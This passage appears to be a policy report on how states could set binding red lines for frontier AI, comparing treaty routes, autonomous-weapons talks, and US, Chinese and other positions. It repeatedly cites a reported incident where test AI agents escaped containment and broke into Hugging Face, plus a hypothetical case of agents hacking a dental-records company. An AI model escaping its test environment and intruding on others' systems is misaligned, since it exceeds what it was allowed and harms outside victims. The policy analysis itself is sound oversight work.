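| Framework convention with later protocols | As for a new treaty | The same, with a separate decision on each protocol | Two or three years, then at least two more for a protocol | States that ratify each text | As for a new treaty, and any state can decline a protocol |
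| Protocol to an existing treaty | The meetings of that treaty's members | The existing treaty's rule, often consensus | From two years to never | Members that accept the protocol | Any member, under consensus |
| Matching national laws | An informal group of host states | Each legislature's own | Months to a few years | Companies under those countries' laws | Each government, for its own country |
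| Security Council decision | The 15 members of the Council | Nine votes and no veto | Weeks or months | All UN members | The United States, China, Russia, France or the UK |

The speeds are rough estimates from earlier agreements.

### What each route needs

A new treaty can be quick if its supporters do not wait for its opponents. In May 1996 states failed to agree on a ban on landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that are especially cruel or indiscriminate. That October, Canada invited willing states to write a ban outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, because they feared Russia and wanted mines for defence.

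States moved even faster after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. That September, they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which entered into force in October. The United States and the Soviet Union signed immediately. The convention only requires governments to warn other countries of accidents that could affect them, which is much easier to accept than a prohibition. A similar treaty on AI incidents would meet one of Türk's requests and give governments a record of how often models escape, though it would not create a red line.

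A framework convention sets general duties and creates institutions, but leaves specific limits to protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. Climate negotiators took five years to get from their 1992 convention to the Kyoto Protocol, which did not enter into force until 2005.

This route suits frontier AI fairly well, because the tests that a red line would depend on are still immature. The convention could set up a technical body and require incident reports while experts improved the tests, and a protocol could then prohibit unauthorised intrusion by AI systems. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a vote that binds them all, without new ratifications. Members of an AI treaty would need the same power to keep its computing thresholds up to date.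 The main risk is that governments sign the convention, take credit for it and never agree on a protocol.

Adding a protocol to an existing treaty saves the work of building institutions, but the protocol inherits that treaty's members, decision rule and assumptions. The UN cybercrime convention, which seems suited to a rule against AI break-ins, makes hacking an offence only when it is intentional, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. Its members also can't consider a protocol until at least 60 states have joined.

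Host states could instead pass matching national laws. The Financial Action Task Force, whose members include the United States and China, has worked this way against money laundering since 1989. Its standards are not legally binding, but governments write them into national law, review one another's performance and publish a list of countries that fall short. Banks then treat business with those countries as risky. A similar arrangement for AI could begin as soon as a few governments agreed on a text. But the laws would be easy to repeal, and courts in some countries might read the same words more loosely than courts in others.

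The Security Council has already used its binding powers to require new laws. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. It passed about seven months after the United States first proposed it. Requiring states to stop AI developers from offering working help with biological weapons would be a modest extension of that resolution. A rule on AI escape would be harder to pass, since the United States or China could veto it. Each could also veto any later measure to enforce the rule against itself. Other countries could reasonably complain that the Council's 15 members were making law for all 193 UN member states.

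### The test case of autonomous weapons

Both Türk and Guterres want a ban on autonomous weapons, and states have discussed rules for them under the CCW for 13 years. The CCW has 128 member states and five protocols, each covering a type of weapon or a danger that weapons leave behind. It has banned a weapon before armies used it widely at least once, when a 1995 protocol prohibited blinding lasers.

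In 2023, CCW members told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This mandate, reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on a later CCW meeting, left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group could meet for only ten days a year and had to decide by consensus.

Support for starting negotiations grew as the experts worked. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries declared the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 did so a year later. But the CCW itself was functioning poorly. Its 2025 annual meeting lasted one day and had no general debate because the regional groups had struggled to find a chair.

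The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks at a later meeting. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the report heavily watered down. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

Support in the General Assembly was broader still. In October 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported that 163 states had supported the latest resolution there. A similar resolution had won 156 votes in committee the year before, with the United States and Russia voting against it. The United States had voted for the first such resolution in 2023. These resolutions keep the subject on the Assembly's agenda but do not open treaty talks.

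Many states that vote for a resolution in New York do not ask for a treaty in Geneva. Halfway through the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The gap is partly because only two-thirds of UN members belong to the CCW. If all 98 supporters belong, they make up 77% of its membership, which would be enough to adopt a treaty at a conference that decided by a two-thirds vote.

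### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. UN and Red Cross leaders had called it the "clearest path available" to treaty negotiations, according to UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*. On the first day, Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports. Türk also appealed for a treaty, warning that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible.

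Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to talk informally all week. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines.

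Løvold describes how the text then became weaker. It began as a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority supported. By Friday night it had become a plan for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under a draft from about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions that Guterres had asked for on Monday.

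The experts will now work on this undefined instrument, again by consensus, and report in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but also a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The decision is some progress, since the members have at least agreed to work on an instrument. But the experts had a fairly similar task in 2023, and neither mandate required the result to be binding.

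States missed Guterres's 2026 target, having neither concluded a treaty nor started negotiating one. Sources differ on which he called for, with Human Rights Watch (2025) reporting that he wanted a treaty concluded by 2026 and ABC News describing the target as starting negotiations.

Russia and the United States resisted binding rules. Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also opposed them, while France and Germany looked for compromises that would leave part of the instrument or its legal status open. If states had been able to vote, the treaty's supporters would probably have won, but many of the countries that make or use advanced weapons might then not have joined.

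The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that some campaigners had already called for a separate process before the conference ended. They would model it on the landmine talks or the Oslo Process, in which Norway led willing states to a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the nuclear inspection agency, who thinks supporters may go elsewhere if the talks in 2027 and 2028 produce nothing, though Løvold would not wait for the outcome of those talks.

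Civilian AI may be easier to negotiate over than autonomous weapons, because armies want those weapons, while no government wants a company's model to break out of a test and attack other people's computers. A consensus rule would still let a single state block agreement, so supporters of an AI treaty should settle the decision rule before they discuss any prohibition, and insist that states can vote if consensus fails.

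### The Council of Europe's AI convention

States have already written one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the UK, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, but none had done so a year after it opened.

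Article 16 requires each member to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that the member itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not require members to set any red lines, so a government that considered police facial recognition and decided it was acceptable would comply. The duty also would not cover a model's behaviour or capabilities unless a member chose to go further.

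The convention also has large exemptions. Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law. It does not cover national defence at all. A government could therefore use the same surveillance system to detect welfare fraud and to catch spies, and the convention would require the safeguards only when the system is used to detect fraud.

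The convention's research exemption is a bigger problem for Türk's examples. It excludes research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such research. A lawyer could argue that the tests threatened the privacy of people whose data the agents might reach, but the developer could dispute this. A red line on testing environments should therefore apply to research from the start.

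Members can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the same risks. This flexibility made it easier for countries with different legal systems to sign, but two members could end up with very different rules for the same developer.

The convention would be a reasonable place for Guterres's red lines on courts, healthcare and policing, perhaps in a protocol, but it is poorly suited to limiting frontier AI. The United States took part in the talks and signed, but signing alone does not bind it to the treaty's duties. China did not take part, and once the convention is in force, any existing member could veto inviting China to join.

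### Waiting for the United States and China

Negotiators must also decide how many states, and which ones, have to ratify a treaty before it enters into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is the usual cautionary example. India blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked forum that works by consensus, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors, ratify it, so any one of them can block it.

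Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The negotiators sensibly named these states because a ban that left out a likely nuclear power might not have persuaded its rivals to stop testing, but doing so let any one of the 44 hold up the whole treaty.

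The treaty has still been useful. A provisional organisation built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests. Almost every other country had stopped testing by the end of the 1990s. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. If an AI treaty stalled in the same way, the organisation running it might collect reports and compare satellite images, but it could not send inspectors into a data centre.

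There are several ways to set the condition:

| Condition | Precedent | What happened | Effect on an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number of states | Landmine ban: 40 | In force 15 months after signing | It could start soon, perhaps without either main host state |
| Named states | Nuclear test ban: 44 | Not in force after 30 years | The United States or China could keep it from starting |
| A share of the activity | Montreal Protocol: 11 states with two-thirds of consumption of the chemicals | In force in under 16 months | It would depend on which activity negotiators counted |
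| Named states, with a waiver | Latin American nuclear-free zone | In force from 1969 among states that waived the condition | Willing states could start while others waited |

A compromise based on share of activity could recreate the veto, depending on how the share is defined. If states with two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity had to ratify, any country with more than a third could hold up the treaty, and the United States has far more than that. Negotiators could instead count the supply of advanced chips and chip-making machines, which would give more weight to the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

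Taiwan is not a UN member, so it could not join a treaty open only to states. The World Trade Organization admitted it in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", which avoided calling it a country. An AI treaty would need a similar formula, because it could not control the chips reliably without Taiwan, but China might refuse to sign a text that included it.

There is a good argument for waiting for both main host states, because a treaty without them would cover little frontier development. Its members might also put their own companies at a disadvantage, and a developer could move its riskiest tests to a country outside the treaty. States that did not help write the treaty may be reluctant to accept it later.

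But waiting would give each of the two a reason to delay while the other hesitated. A smaller group could meanwhile train inspectors, agree on tests and learn which parts of the text don't work. It could also apply the rules to foreign companies that sell to its members' citizens, as the EU already does with its AI Act.

The treaty should probably take effect after perhaps 20 ratifications, even if the United States and China have not joined. A rule that developers must stop their agents from breaking into other people's systems is a small burden compared with the damage it prevents, and could apply immediately. Duties that would put a country at a serious competitive disadvantage, such as a cap on computing power, could wait until both countries had joined. A conference held then would let the new members ask for changes.

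### Making states and companies comply

The treaty should first require each member to pass a national law that binds companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to make violations a crime for people on its territory and for its citizens abroad. More than 25 years after the convention took effect, dozens of members still lacked complete laws. An AI treaty could avoid some of this delay by requiring a state to show that its law and regulator are in place before it ratifies.

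The regulator would need powers to demand records, stop a test and keep a model off the market. It should also have to tell other affected governments about an incident, as the nuclear accident convention requires. Annual reports to the treaty's members would help them notice a country whose regulator never finds anything.

Suspending a model is the most valuable immediate penalty, because it limits further harm and costs the company money. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the host state can order the suspension and verify it. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the EU. The treaty could widen a suspension by obliging every member to block commercial access until the repair was complete. These measures would not work well for a model that the public had already downloaded.

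Trade limits could pressure countries outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol required its members to stop importing the chemicals it controlled from non-members, and later to stop exporting them to non-members. A country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. This worked partly because the members included most of the large producers, and because industry was developing substitutes.

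The same method could deter a small country from becoming a haven for reckless developers. Members could refuse to sell it advanced chips or let its models into their markets. This would be much less effective against the United States, because American companies design most of the best chips and giving up American models would hurt members' own businesses. Excluded countries might also challenge the limits under trade law, and members would probably cite security exceptions in response. Trade limits are therefore most useful for keeping new developers within the rules, and are unlikely to persuade a reluctant superpower to join.

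Liability gives victims compensation, which a ban does not. Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage on the ground even if it was not careless. A nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of Canada's claim. Under the due diligence rule that Türk's office relies on, a victim's government would have to show that the developer's host state had failed to take reasonable care. A strict liability rule for AI would remove that requirement, and the host state could recover the money from the developer or require it to carry insurance.

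States will also disagree about whether a breach has happened. They could agree in advance to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but its cases often last years, and governments frequently opt out of clauses that require this. Under the Montreal Protocol's gentler procedure, a ten-member committee looks into a problem and usually offers help before the full membership considers penalties. An AI treaty would need a faster first step, such as a technical panel that could recommend within days that a model stay suspended during the legal dispute.

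Withdrawal is the weak point of all these tools. A state might leave just as one of its companies was about to cross a red line. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal after three months' notice, which would be too short for AI. A year would be better, and the state should remain responsible for any breach that happened before it left.

### One breach under two routes

Suppose that one morning an engineer at an AI company sees that agents in a test have reached the internet without permission. Her manager lets the test continue. That evening the agents break into a dental-records company in another country. The illustrative rule proposed earlier gives the AI company an hour to stop the affected runs and a day to report a breach.

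The table shows how the case would proceed if both countries had joined a new treaty with the enforcement tools just described, and if they instead had matching national laws and no treaty.

| Time | New treaty | Matching national laws |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10 am: the engineer sees the connection | The one-hour limit starts under the host state's law | The same |
| Tuesday, 11 am: the runs continue | The company is in breach | The same |
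| Thursday: the victim finds the intrusion but does not know its source | The victim's government alerts the treaty's staff, and every member must check with its developers | The victim's government asks other governments, which may or may not help |
| Friday: the developer recognises its own agents | It reports to its regulator and the victim; the regulator must also inform the treaty's staff and the victim's government | It reports to its regulator and the victim; the regulator informs other governments only if its own law requires this |
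| The next month | Other members keep the model off their markets until independent experts have checked the repair | The host regulator checks the repair; other countries decide separately whether to block the model |
| Afterwards | The victim's government can claim compensation from the host state | The victim can sue the company, probably in a foreign court |

On the first day, the two routes work the same way because both need a national regulator to act. If that regulator is honest and well staffed, it will fine the company, make it seal the testing environment and hold back the release. This will end the danger, though the victim may have some trouble getting compensation without a treaty.

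The difference would be clearer if the host government ordered the regulator to approve the release before the repair was finished, to protect the company from a foreign rival about to launch a better model. Under matching laws, the government might be breaking its own law, but it would owe other countries nothing beyond the ordinary duty to prevent harm across borders. Those countries could complain and close their own markets to the model.

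Under the treaty, the host state's approval would itself be a breach. The technical panel could recommend within days that the suspension continue, and the other members would have to keep blocking the model. If the government still refused to comply, they could impose trade limits. A small host state would probably then give in. The United States or China might well accept the limits or leave the treaty, but leaving would require a year's notice, so either country would still be bound when the claim for compensation arrived.

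## Where the states that would have to agree stand

Türk's request depends mainly on the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. The US government rejects global regulation of AI. China supports it, though mostly in terms too general to restrict Chinese companies. Despite this disagreement, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

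### The United States

American officials have said much the same thing about UN governance for more than a year. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In February 2026 he led the American delegation to the AI summit in India. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of his speech there. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vice President JD Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

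In September 2026, Trump attacked a "globalist scheme" and told the Assembly that the people who predicted disaster from AI were the same ones who had predicted it from global warming. A brief from the UN's Scientific Panel about the Hugging Face incident, dated the day before his attack, warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* In November Trump again opposed global rules that could stifle AI, but he also spoke of harmful elements that needed careful management, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

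He has been more open to international action on biological weapons. In his 2025 speech to the Assembly, he offered to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. His proposal would not limit AI, but a rule against AI that helps people make such weapons would serve the same purpose.

At home, the administration prefers voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, asked Trump in September to publish it. Other governments have reason to want it published too, because they cannot rely on an American review without knowing what a model had to pass.

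On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, which run many of the world's largest data centres, are not among the six. The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

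| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own group of staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical controls on its models |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying |

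External audits would provide some of the verification Türk asked for. But a company can hire an auditor by December 31 without changing how it tests its models, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five promises prohibits anything or requires a company to report an incident.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. That would be a considerable change of approach. On the day of the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

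Members of Congress have proposed more ambitious bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
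- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

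The SAFE AI Act would have dealt best with the attack on Hugging Face because it covers unintended harm and puts inspectors where the testing happens. The MONITOR Act's approval before release would come too late to prevent an escape during testing.

None of these proposals is law, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, with better prospects now that Democrats have won control of Congress, but Trump could veto it. A treaty would be harder still because it needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The United States is therefore more likely to accept a red line first through domestic law or an understanding between presidents than through a treaty.

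### China

China's main statement on AI governance is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023. It calls for AI to remain under human control, for all countries to have an equal right to develop it, and for discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern it. In July 2026 China launched an institution of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. In Shanghai that month, Guterres called the organization the "natural development" of Xi's initiative.

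The new organisation suits Guterres's priority of building capacity better than Türk's call for red lines. Its members could adopt common safety tests, and Xi called in Shanghai for shared rules and technical standards. But an organisation without the United States can't bring American and Chinese rules closer together, which is what Türk asked for.

China's domestic rules are stricter than American federal law in that the government can keep a model off the market. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service must not produce content the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow it. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material.

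These rules were designed mainly to control what AI tells people. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public. A Chinese developer whose agents escaped containment during a test would therefore not breach them, although it might breach China's cybersecurity law. Official technical guidance from 2025 discusses loss of control over AI but is not binding. China could quite easily add containment tests to its existing assessments, but a foreign government would still have to trust the Chinese regulator's results.

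### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Agreement to talk about safety protocols |
| September, New York (ministers) | First AI dialogue of Trump's second term; US proposal for incident notifications |
| September, Washington | Agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents |
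| November, Shenzhen | By the American account, agreement on human involvement in military decisions |

The May agreement was modest. To Vima described it as a sign of how fiercely the United States and China compete. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned their rivalry over technology.

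In September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the AI talks took place alongside trade consultations. Roytburg describes them as the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden. Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

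On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later, standing beside him, Xi called for AI to develop "always under human control". Xi also proposed continuing the dialogue and working together to prevent misuse, according to the Chinese summary reported by Stan (2026) in *'Always under human control'*. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs but quotes analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

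By November, Bessent's plans had gone further. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. This is close to what Türk wanted from them, though neither side has agreed to prohibit anything on frontier models. The incident alerts could help them agree on prohibitions, because officials would have to decide what counts as a serious incident. If they include an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers, they will already have much of the definition of a breach.

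Military AI is the one area where the United States and China have agreed on something like a red line. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a political statement with no means of verification. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described a much wider commitment in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second limit is much narrower, since a single drone strike is a military decision but hardly a major operation. Like Türk, Bessent spoke only of human involvement, which is weaker than control.

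The Chinese account is vaguer. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a reprint of Xinhua's report, writes that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for human control, but does not mention a military agreement. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Treating Bessent's version as a settled commitment would be unwise until the United States and China publish a common text.

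Chips are the hardest issue between the United States and China. One of Xi's main requests in September was for looser American export controls, according to Roytburg. The Commerce Department instead tightened them on 16 November and restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power abroad. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, and that China was ordering few of them while it developed its own. In principle, the United States could offer more chips in return for inspections of how China uses them. But Bessent also called America's technological lead its best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so the administration is unlikely to give up that lead in return for a promise. The trade truce that has helped keep the talks going runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen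 even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Europe, South Korea and the chip suppliers

The EU is the largest power that already accepts binding limits on AI. Besides its prohibitions, it has imposed safety duties on the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Its leading developer, the French company Mistral, is much smaller than its American rivals, so the EU's influence comes mostly from its market. The president of the European Commission backed the Finnish-led call for mandatory testing. The EU would probably support red lines, but it has delayed its rules on high-risk systems, which suggests that it also worries about its companies' competitiveness.

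The UK matters more than its computing capacity suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and AISI is one of the most experienced government testers of frontier models. It is less clear whether the UK would support binding rules. Like the United States, it refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill.

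South Korea's AI Basic Act, which Türk praised, took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. Companies must also tell users about generative AI and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending. The law is a good example of the general duties Türk wants, but it has no list of prohibited practices. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is very little for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

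South Korea is also a chip supplier, along with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. Each has a different reason for caution about using that position to enforce red lines:

- **Taiwan** depends on American military support. It restricted exports to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC in 2025.
- **The Netherlands** has never licensed ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, to sell them to China. EU law governs much of Dutch AI policy, but the government issues export licences itself.
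- **Japan** supplies chip-making machines and specialised chemicals. Its 2025 law on AI promotes research and use, and sets no penalties for companies.

These governments are used to restricting technology for security reasons, usually against China and under American pressure. None appears to have offered to withhold chips from a developer that crosses a red line, whatever its nationality. Withholding them from an American company would mean defying their most important ally.

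The United States is also organising the suppliers for its own purposes through its Pax Silica initiative, which aims at reliable supply chains, trustworthy systems and economic value, according to The National (2026). Japan, South Korea and the UK were among the first countries to sign its declaration in December 2025. The group could in theory keep the chip records that inspectors would need, but China would have little reason to trust those records unless it could check them too.

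### Developing countries

Many developing countries worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. Guterres said in Shanghai that a third of humanity was offline, and that many developing countries received very little of the hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said. China helped secure the General Assembly's first resolution on building AI capacity, which passed by consensus in 2024.

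At the Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister put human judgment and control over AI first, but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads the warning as an attack on American chip controls, or on rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Pakistan is a founding member of China's organisation.

Countries that have never built a frontier model could reasonably fear a treaty that tracked advanced chips. It would give suppliers another reason to refuse sales, and these countries might lose access to hardware they wanted for hospitals or farming. Negotiators could reduce the problem by exempting small purchases and guaranteeing access to any state that follows the rules.

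The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 gave little support to binding limits. The first AI summit, in Britain in 2023, had concentrated on safety. The New Delhi Declaration instead stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, according to MeriTalk, an approach close to the American one. Developing countries will not automatically support Türk's request, even though most of them voted for his second term.

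### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement addressed to the US government. It had 1,386 signatures when Pielemeier compared it with other open letters in November. The employees argued that competition pushes companies and countries towards new capabilities and gets in the way of safety work. They asked the government to help "buy time to address emerging risks" and strengthen oversight.

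Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the same idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that Türk welcomed. According to Global Issues, as well as time for safeguards, he wanted outside evaluation, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed, although agreeing with the essay doesn't commit their companies to anything.

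Amodei was more specific at the Security Council 11 days later. He suggested that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which weakens the usual claim that competition prevents companies from slowing down.

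These requests overlap with Türk's on evaluation and incident reports, but they differ in what they would restrict. Pacing would limit how fast companies advance, but a developer could go slowly and still release something dangerous. A red line forbids a particular act at any speed. Türk also insisted on legal duties, whatever companies agreed among themselves, and judged AI by its effects on all human rights. The employees' statement is closer to his position in calling for government action, but it is addressed to only one government.

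Companies need government help to slow down together. Rivals that privately agreed to delay their products could be accused of breaking competition law, and a company that slowed down alone could lose customers to one that did not. Amodei and Altman therefore have a good commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want common rules.

Their commercial interests are also a reason for some suspicion. Roytburg observes that the demanding tests they propose would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet, and that both sell closed models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was the bigger danger. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also did not back the call for common action. A rule against specific conduct, such as unauthorised intrusion, would be harder to use against small competitors than a licensing system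 with expensive tests.

### Objections to red lines made through the UN

The Trump administration argues that sovereignty entitles each country to decide for itself how to use and govern AI. A treaty would leave the United States more choice than American speeches imply, because it would bind the country only if the Senate or the president accepted it. The United States has already let international inspectors into its chemical plants under a treaty it chose to join. Its sovereignty is also harmed if a foreign developer's AI agents break into American computers, and it needs other governments' cooperation to stop that. The argument that joining is voluntary is weaker where treaty members restrict trade with outsiders, since a country might then join under pressure.

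**Cheating by rivals.** If the United States obeyed a limit and China secretly ignored it, China could gain a military or commercial advantage. This is a serious objection to a cap on computing power, because hidden sites could be hard to find and the reward for cheating would be large. It is a much weaker objection to a rule against AI agents breaking into outsiders' systems during tests, because a developer gains almost nothing from such an accident and the victim may notice it. Negotiators should begin with limits like this one, where honest states lose little if somebody cheats. The rule would not stop governments from using AI for deliberate espionage, which neither country is likely to give up.

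According to Global Issues, Türk's answer to the objection that limits would slow innovation was that nobody should have to give up human rights for the sake of progress. That is a fair moral point, but it does not show that the slowdown would be small, and people whom a delayed medicine might have cured have a right to life too. A better answer is that the slowdown depends on the limit. The moratorium that rights groups proposed would stop a great deal of useful work, while a duty to isolate tests properly and halt the affected runs after a breach would take a developer some time and money. That duty might even protect innovation, since a disaster would probably lead to harsher, hastily written rules.

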